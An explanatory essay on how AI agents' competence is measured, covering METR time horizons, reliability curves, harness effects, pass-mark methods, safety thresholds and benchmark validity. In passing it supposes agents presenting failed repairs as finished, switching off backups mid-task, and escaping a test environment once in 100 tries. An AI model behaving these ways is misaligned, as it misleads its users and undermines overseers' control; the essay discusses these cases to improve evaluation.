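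But agents are easier to experiment on than people, because an agent can repeat a task thousands of times without remembering earlier attempts. De Luc tested whether his degrees were equal by mixing hot and cold water, and the closest equivalent for agents is the double cancellation test. METR's usual eight attempts are too few for this test, because a measured success rate near 50% would typically be off by about 18 percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a five-point difference between two agents' success rates would take about 1,600 attempts by each agent, which is affordable for short tasks but expensive for tasks that take a person a week.

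Many decisions don't need equal steps. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, from a recent debate among psychometricians, notes that decisions based on tests are often binary or use only a rough order. The owner of the faulty calendar can choose between two agents if she knows which is more likely to repair it. She would need equal steps only to judge whether next year's upgrade is likely to improve her agent as much as this year's did.

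## Where a minimum level of competence could be set

The owner of the faulty calendar may know which of two agents is better without knowing whether either is good enough. To decide that, she has to specify the kind of task, the success rate she needs, the conditions the agent will work under, and the consequences of a failure. She might accept an agent that completes 90% of the repairs a newcomer could make in an hour, working alone in the harness she will use, for no more than $20 each, if she can undo a bad repair the next morning. If she leaves out any of these criteria, two people could agree on every test result for an agent and still disagree about whether it passes.

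### Horizons above 50%

METR's usual time horizon fixes a kind of task and a success rate, but the rate is only 50%, which METR chose because it is the easiest to estimate. The same curve also gives horizons at higher rates. If an agent has a slope of 0.6 per doubling and must succeed at a rate p, its tasks have to be shorter than its 50% horizon by this many doublings:

ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6

For an 80% success rate, tasks must be ln 4 / 0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter than the agent's 50% horizon, which makes them about five times shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes therefore has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. For a 99% success rate, tasks must be ln 99 / 0.6, or 7.7, doublings shorter, which is about 200 times, so the same agent's 99% horizon is 18 seconds.

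Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of a task, counted in human working time, whether it has just started or nearly finished. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

p = 0.5^(t / h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task an agent can complete with probability p is therefore t = h × ln p / ln 0.5, where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time. For the agent with a 60-minute horizon, an 80% success rate limits tasks to 0.32 × 60, or 19 minutes, and a 99% rate limits them to 0.0145 × 60, or 52 seconds. Sinha and colleagues' running totals follow the same formula, with steps in place of human minutes. Ord similarly explains that a long task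 consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how things fail over time:

p = 0.5^((t / h)^κ)

This is Ord's curve when κ is 1. If κ is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, and Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6.

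| Curve for an agent with a 60-minute horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 12 minutes | 18 seconds | 23% |
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |

The constant rate fits worst, but the data don't show whether the logistic or the Weibull curve fits best. In Hamilton's comparison, each of these two curves fitted better for seven models, and the logistic fitted slightly better overall. They also did about equally well when METR tested them on tasks left out of the fit. The two curves nearly agree around a 50% success rate, where most of the information is, but differ at high success rates. Ord notes that on METR's data the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic figure.

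Even the 80% horizon depends on which curve is fitted to the data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. This agrees with the logistic calculation above but doesn't independently support it, because METR reads both horizons off the same logistic curve. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten that curve and lower the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves raise it by up to 100% for recent models.

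Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take a far larger suite, which METR estimates would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The number is so high because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score only just rules out a failure rate above 1%. The tasks must also be almost free of faults. If a broken scoring program made 2% of them impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. A buyer who demands 99% success on half-hour repairs cannot use any published horizon to check whether an agent achieves it.

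### Whether agents become safer as they go

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate seem to fall over time even if the rate is constant on every task, so Hamilton's result doesn't show that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, which averages 41%, while a single constant rate for all tasks would predict 25%.

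Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) calculated that any logistic curve with a slope of up to about 0.69 per doubling could come from a mixture of constant rates. The agent with a slope of 0.6 is within that range.

Zhao then used repeated runs of the same task to look for real changes in the failure rate. He found no evidence in METR's data that the rate falls during a task, and some evidence that it rises for the best models. This interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. He tested that assumption with a chain of small sums, each using the previous answer and the next entries in two lists of numbers. Qwen3-8B, an open model, attempted each of 100 chains eight times at a length of 24 steps and eight times at 48. The first 24 steps were identical, but the model got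 them all right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there and in 573 of 800 when it continued. Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt. A second open model's success rate on the first 48 steps fell even more, by 31.5 percentage points, when the chain grew from 48 to 96.

These chains are not agent tasks, and repairs of different lengths may not differ in the same way. But the experiment gives a buyer good reason to test an agent on jobs as long as the ones she will give it, because success on short repairs may overstate how well the agent does the same work as part of a longer repair.

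### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles bookings or repairs every day has to succeed repeatedly. If it succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of runs.

Real runs of the same task are far from independent. In METR's data, an agent usually passes every run of a task or fails every run. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, each run would need an 84% success rate, and on a curve with a slope of 0.6 the horizon would be nearly seven times shorter. The agent with a 60-minute horizon would then drop to 9 minutes instead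 of about 26.

This helps anyone with a fixed routine, because she can try each job several times and keep the agent for the jobs it always completes. It helps the owner of the calendar less, because her next fault will be new. Her minimum should be a share of new faults that the agent repairs, and she learns little about that share by trying the same fault eight times.

Rabanser and colleagues count an agent's ability to tell when it is likely to fail as part of reliability, and this ability could considerably change where a minimum is set. Suppose an agent repairs 80 out of 100 faults and correctly reports that it could not repair 18 of the other 20. It presents 82 repairs as finished, and only two are bad. The owner might accept this agent and reject another that repairs 90 faults but presents all 100 as finished, including the 10 it failed to repair.

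### What a failure costs

The required success rate follows from what is at stake. Let v be what a good repair saves the owner and L what an unnoticed bad one costs her, and ignore the agent's fee. Using the agent pays on average when p × v is greater than (1 − p) × L, that is, when

p > L / (v + L)

If a good repair saves $100 and a bad one costs $100, a success rate above 50% is enough. If a bad repair corrupts customers' bookings and costs $4,900, the rate must be above 98%. METR also says that jobs where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

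An agent that succeeds only half the time can still be well worth using when the program's tests catch every bad repair, because after a failure it only has to try again. This explains how an agent's work at its 50% horizon can be useful in software but almost useless where failures are harder to catch.

A sensible minimum would also set a separate limit on rare but severe failures, so that no number of good repairs could offset them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends judging everything an agent does during a task as well as its final result. For example, an agent might deliver a correct repair after switching off the backups. Like a 99% horizon, a limit on severe failures is hard to verify because rarer failures take more runs to observe.

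### The model or the whole system

An agent's score can depend as much on the test conditions as on the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, a figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With a minimum of 80%, the model would have passed in the adapted setup and failed in the standard one.

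*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, explains how the two setups differ, using the version released in September. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
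|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did better with no reasoning in the adapted harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. It was also cheaper to run there, so a minimum that included a budget would have favoured the adapted harness on both performance and cost.

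The dispute began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, it scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model, and reported that two settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. ARC Prize argues that a plain, shared harness treats every company's model alike and leaves the model to select what information to keep. ARC Prize now reports both results.

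Both sides have a point, because they are testing for different purposes. Someone who wants to compare models should keep the harness fixed. The owner of the calendar is buying a complete system, so she needs that system to be competent, however well the model would do in another harness. Someone who fears what a model could do should test it in the best harness available, since a user may build that harness later. The comparison with humans doesn't settle the matter, because ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad but kept their memory between moves.

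*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that, besides the harness, the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the running time and the judge that scores the results affect agents' rankings and decisions to deploy them. A pass mark of 80% is therefore meaningful only if the test is also specified.

### Do some skills come first?

All this would be simpler if competence had a natural floor, a set of skills without which an agent could do nothing useful. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, claim to have found something close to one. Working at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, they built a simulated online shop for computer parts and gave models 150 customer-support tasks. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61%. From the failures they derived five levels:

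1. Tool use. GPT-4o, asked for high-priority tickets, put the word "high" in the field for a ticket's status.
2. Planning. Two models needed a product's identification number to search the orders, but skipped the step of looking it up and entered the product's name instead.
3. Adaptability. Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled as one word, and concluded from the empty result that the shop did not carry it.
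4. Groundedness, or keeping to the facts at hand. One model searched for orders from 2024 after its instructions had given the current year as 2025.
5. Common sense. A customer wrote that her name "under my account should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 tried to rename the account instead of looking her up.

Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that models proficient at levels 3 to 4 may be ready for use with human oversight, which amounts to a proposed minimum.

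The evidence for the order is thin. The paper describes the pattern but leaves counting the failures at each level to future work, and it acknowledges that the skills overlap and can develop in parallel. Inferring the order from failed tasks is also a problem. A model that cannot search the database never gets to interpret Sarah Kim's message, so its common sense goes untested. Weak models would seem to fail at the early levels even if their common sense were excellent.

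A better test would use the scale that the sociologist Louis Guttman proposed in the 1940s. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one, so you can tell which items someone passed from the number of passes. Five skills allow 32 combinations of pass and fail, but only six fit the scale: none, the first, the first two, and so on. Researchers would first need a separate test of each skill. To test common sense alone, for example, they could paste the customer's message and the relevant records into the prompt, so that the agent needed no tools. They would then count how many results would have to change for every agent to fit the scale. If ten agents took all five tests and four of the 50 results had to change, the scale would reproduce 92% of the results, which is above Guttman's usual standard of 90%.

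That standard is easy to meet if nearly every agent passes the tool test and nearly every agent fails the common-sense test, because most results will then fit the hierarchy whether or not the skills are related. Testing the hierarchy therefore requires agents with different abilities, including ordinary chatbots with little training in using tools. A chatbot that understood Sarah Kim's message but could not fill in a search form would be evidence against the hierarchy.

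Even a perfect Guttman scale would show only that the tested agents acquired the skills in that order, perhaps because developers trained tool use first. Adaptability can also make up for weakness elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues observed Claude Sonnet 4.5 invent a customer's email address, then recover from the failed search by searching another way. Tool use is surely necessary for a job that consists of using tools, but that does not establish a minimum for agents in general.

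In practice, businesses have mostly made the job less demanding. Ritchie and colleagues cite a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. With this much supervision, a firm can use an agent that falls well short of any minimum for unaided work.

### How examiners choose a pass mark

Medical boards and other examiners have no natural minimum either, and they have long had to defend the pass marks they choose. A common procedure is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the experts' average estimates for all the questions. Panels often discuss their differences and revise their estimates after seeing how real candidates did.

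For the calendar, the panel could be people who maintain similar programs. Suppose they consider five typical repairs and judge that a barely acceptable contractor would complete them 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. That contractor would complete an average of 3.65 repairs out of five, so the pass mark is 73%. A harder set of repairs would have a lower pass mark, which keeps the standard the same, whereas a fixed mark such as 80% would become stricter as the repairs got harder.

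The method does not transfer perfectly to agents. Experts find it hard to guess such probabilities even for people they have taught, and few have a clear picture of a barely competent agent, so they would probably imagine a person, whose strengths go together in familiar ways. A contractor who can make the hardest repair can almost certainly make the easiest, so a licensing exam can leave many skills untested. But an agent might reach 73% by completing the hard repairs and failing several easy ones. The panel could require agents to pass certain essential tasks as well as the whole test, as some practical exams do.

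Agent testers have results from real people doing the same tasks, which Angoff's panels often lack. METR's contractors succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Requiring a 99% success rate from an agent on such tasks means asking for much more than the person it replaces would deliver, which may be justified if the agent works faster than anyone can check.

Luck also matters near the pass mark. If the owner requires 80 successes on 100 independent tasks, an agent whose true rate is 76% will pass about one time in five. To keep the chance of passing an agent with a true rate of 80% or less to about 5%, she should require 87 successes. That will also reject many agents that are slightly better than she needs. Which mistake is worse depends on how serious a failure would be.

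### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies set safety thresholds to mark the point where an agent is capable enough to need stronger precautions, rather than the point where it is good enough for a buyer to use. The thresholds for AI research mostly concern AI's effect on the pace of research. The table gives Anthropic's threshold as Cotra described it in 2026, OpenAI's from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

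| Company and threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress in capabilities has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
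| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar total cost |

None of these thresholds is defined as a test score. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews test results and other evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching a threshold. Anthropic has to judge both the speed of progress and its cause, and Cotra and the company reached different conclusions.

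Thresholds for autonomy have been no more exact. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists long-range autonomy as a subject for research but sets no threshold for it. Anthropic earlier used a checkpoint similar to a time horizon, based on whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, but it didn't specify a success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, it would complete about 68% of two-hour tasks and 39% of eight-hour ones, so whether it passed would depend on the success rate the reader required.

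A safety threshold may need to be set at a much lower success rate than a threshold for doing a job. An agent that can break out of its test environment once in 100 attempts usually fails, but it is a serious risk because it can try 100 times. Similarly, a company can run ten agents on a research idea and keep the one result that works. If a safety framework requires action only when agents reach 80% success, the response could come too late.

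### OpenAI's automated research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached a minimum of its own: AI that can do research at the level of an intern. It defined a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A year earlier, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had predicted that AI would reach this level by September 2026 and do more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported.

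The definition specifies the kind of task and one of the conditions, but not a success rate, the consequences of failure, or a limit on how much direction the human may provide. A system that needs a researcher to correct it every hour could qualify, as could one that needs only a sentence of instruction at the start of the week.

OpenAI also disclosed that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (Fortune, 2026). This shows that researchers find the agents worth using. But as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Three days that an agent spends on a failed experiment add as much to the total as three days on a successful one.

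METR's measurements suggest how much depends on the missing success rate. The longest horizon in November was roughly 40 hours. If an agent with that horizon also had a slope of 0.6, it would complete about 61% of tasks that take a person three working days. It would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about eight hours, and 90% only on tasks of up to about three hours. The agent would therefore count as a research intern if a rate of about 61% were enough, but not if 80% or 90% were required.

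## What a score says about work outside the test

OpenAI's researchers and the owner of the faulty calendar both want to know how an agent will do at their own work, which differs from the tasks in a test suite like METR's. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. One way to check it is to compare test scores with results on the job. In several such comparisons from 2026, agents generally did worse at real work than their scores suggested. Estimates of the gap vary widely, partly because what counts as success differs between the tests and the jobs.

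### Work that no program can check

A program can check the answers to most of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, and companies train agents heavily on similar tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check success quickly. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Scores on checkable tasks could therefore rise much faster than the ability to do other work.

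METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America. The task probably came from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the test has to use human ratings as its standard. A model could lose marks for disagreeing with the raters when they were wrong, though a model that often disagrees with careful readers is more likely to be missing something.

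In the other task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. It also quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These accounts are compatible if the bar is lower than usefulness. A design might be clear and feasible enough to count as competent work, but still not be worth weeks of METR's staff time to build. The employees' verdict matters more for deciding whether to hand test design to an agent today. The comparison with the bar is more informative about progress, because "not useful" would describe the designs from both years.

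Coarse grading can hide steady improvement. The LessWrong post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving 12 models released over three years the same task, reproducing a piece of research. An ability that seemed to have appeared suddenly had followed a predictable trend, which finer grading would have shown years earlier. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, still expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to be difficult to establish.

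A model that does well on tasks with checkable answers can still show poor judgement on open-ended ones. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

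Even in software, a program's tests can miss much of what makes a repair acceptable. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes running an agent on a small set of real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, METR also found that maintainers would not accept many of the repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests.

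Rejections like these shorten an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes when automated tests score its repairs, and maintainers would reject one in five of the repairs that pass, whatever their length. For maintainers to accept half of its repairs, the agent has to pass the tests 62.5% of the time. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, that cuts the 50% horizon to 33 minutes. The 80% horizon drops to zero, because maintainers would accept 80% of the repairs only if every one passed the tests, and the curve predicts less than 100% success on a task of any length.

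### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also study how well agents do the tasks their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether researchers' coding agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on longer tasks. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of the tasks in that group, they would have completed fewer than 30% without intervention. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also tilts the sample towards work with clear results, where agents tend to do better.

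OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). By comparison, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks on METR's suite.

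Google has released similar data in Gemini 4 Argon's model card, which describes the model and its test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared both companies' internal results with benchmark-based horizons. He used 80% horizons and estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch Capabilities Index scores because METR had not measured every model. He also compared the internal results with AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project.

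| Source of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index score of the matching model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Index scores of the leading models on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them badly overstate what agents can do.

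There is little doubt that models do worse on work outside the test than on benchmark tasks. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. But the two kinds of horizon measure different things, so a ratio of 33 between them does not mean that benchmarks exaggerate ability 33-fold.

One difference is whose time is counted. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of the same project. If the companies' estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a 12-minute internal task would take one of METR's contractors 1 to 3.6 hours. That alone would reduce the ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

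Impossible tasks could also shorten the internal horizons, which is one of the objections Naam lists in an addendum. Test designers remove tasks that nobody can complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a fault that does not exist or to make a bad idea work. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its former length, even though the agent is no less able.

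Measuring the horizons at 80% success instead of 50% also widens the gap between them. If OpenAI's 46% and its 12-minute horizon are based on the same definition of success, the curve through them reaches 50% at a little over two hours. Its slope is about 0.4, flatter than the 0.6 typical of METR's curves. The benchmark-based horizon would then be about 15 times as long as the internal one at 50% success, compared with 33 times at 80%.

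The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain too. Critics told Naam that the Epoch index may not be the best measure, and an index score can only roughly predict a time horizon. The reanalysis that found METR's 80% horizons to be about ten times too long would, if correct, remove much of the gap by itself. These corrections overlap, so multiplying them all together would overstate their combined effect. Other differences could make the true gap larger. Researchers can choose to give agents the tasks that suit them, and the internal horizons are too long if they count success after human help.

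Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, the two companies in the comparison. This matters much less for the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare matching models, than for the largest ratios, which compare the two companies' internal results with the leading models from any company.

Naam's evidence about growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. A constant difference in how fast people work would not slow the growth, but a change in the mix of tasks might. OpenAI found that researchers gave agents longer and higher-level work over time, so a three-hour task in October may have been harder for an agent than a three-hour task in June. To test whether agents improved more slowly or the tasks got harder, a company could keep a random sample of the June tasks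 and run each new agent on them.

### Paid work

Paid work provides another check, since a client or employer has already decided that the task is worth money. GDPval (2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced documents such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation compared each document with a model's version, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better almost half the time, and GPT-5's about 40% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached about 71% in December 2025.

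The Remote Labor Index (2025), by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animated videos, architectural plans and computer games. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

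These scores are too old to describe current agents, but they are still worth comparing because the same model took both tests within weeks. GPT-5 matched professionals on about 40% of the paid tasks in GDPval and almost none of those in the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index projects are longer, but that explains only part of the gap. Given GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes and a slope of 0.6, we would expect it to succeed on about 36% of seven-hour tasks, the average length in GDPval, and about 14% of 29-hour tasks. The first prediction is close to the real result, perhaps by luck, but the second is about eight times the actual rate.

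The kind of work probably explains much of the rest. Many GDPval tasks produce a document, which language models are good at writing, while many of the freelance projects produce a video, a 3D model or a set of files that must work together. The standards also differ. An expert comparing two reports may prefer the AI's despite a flaw, but a client cannot use an animation that breaks halfway through. Paid tasks are therefore not necessarily representative of paid work in general. A law firm would learn more from the legal tasks in GDPval than from either benchmark's overall score.

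### Training towards the test

A score can also rise because companies train agents on tasks like those in the test. The post *How to game the METR plot* explains how this could happen with METR's original suite, even if nobody copied any tasks. HCAST's makers published a short description of every task. Most of the tasks lasting roughly one and a half to three and a half hours were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could write thousands of practice tasks on these topics, or buy them from a supplier, and train its agent on them.

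Suppose a company trains its agent on the kinds of task that make up 8 of the 14 in this range. The agent passes three of those eight before the training and seven afterwards, and it passes two of the other six both times. Its overall success rate rises from 36% to 64%. If its results at other task lengths rose similarly, then with a slope of 0.6 its time horizon would become nearly four times as long, even though it had improved only at the kinds of task it practised.

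The agent in this example has gained a real ability, which would benefit a customer who needs cybersecurity work. But its longer horizon is not evidence that it can do other kinds of work that take as long. Memorising the answers would be worse, because then the agent might not improve even at new cybersecurity tasks.

Companies have commercial reasons to improve their models at programming and machine learning, and OpenAI has openly said that it trains its Codex models for such skills. The post does not accuse companies of training for METR's graph, but training for these skills raises the score in the same way. The post also suggests that a lack of relevant training may have lowered the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four. The longer range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic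 may have avoided training on for safety reasons. The zero pulled the fitted curve down, which helps explain the model's horizon of 59 minutes.

A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, defended another part of the method. The post's author had suggested that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve, but the employee tried a different curve and still found exponential growth. The author largely accepted this and said the bigger risk was the choice of topics, which match the companies' priorities. METR has raised a similar possibility about its own results. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes its suggestion that agents do better on MirrorCode than on the January suite because MirrorCode's tasks have precise, checkable specifications, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

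Private tasks protect against memorisation but not against practice on the same topics. A better check is to add kinds of task that companies have had no reason to train on and see whether agents improve at those too. The owner of the calendar can run a similar check on her own program, using 30 faults that her contractors have already repaired. She would hide the repairs, run the agent on each fault, and ask a contractor to review the results. This would give her a rough estimate of how well the agent works on her program. If the contractor accepted 24 of the 30 results, the agent's true acceptance rate on similar faults would probably be between about 61% and 92%.

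### Whether higher-scoring agents speed people up

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, randomly choosing for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The best models already had time horizons of almost an hour. But the developers knew their projects well, and at the ratios METR found, an hour of a newcomer's work takes a maintainer only 3 to 12 minutes. An agent that could save a newcomer an hour could easily take a maintainer longer to instruct and correct than the time it saved.

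That result comes from tools that are long out of date. METR began a second trial later in 2025, and in February 2026 it estimated that developers from the first trial now took roughly a fifth less time with AI, though it could not rule out that AI made no difference. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the trial, so the true gain was probably larger.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make the same training script run faster. Each participant had eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is direct evidence that a newer model can save people time,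 but it comes from a single task whose result a computer can measure.

Agents also show signs of usefulness outside tests. Several teams at OpenAI had held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

The most ambitious attempt to connect scores with real work is METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on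 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

If so, agents that score well on tests are also doing valuable research. But the main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index. It supports the claim that agents help Anthropic build models that score better on benchmarks, but not necessarily models that are better at everything else. The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. The central figure is 1.9, but other choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

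METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that METR found what it was looking for. He adds that public models alone could instead suggest one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

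Cotra calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and the two had contributed equally, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
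2. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, output rises only with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain therefore needs four to nine times as much labour.
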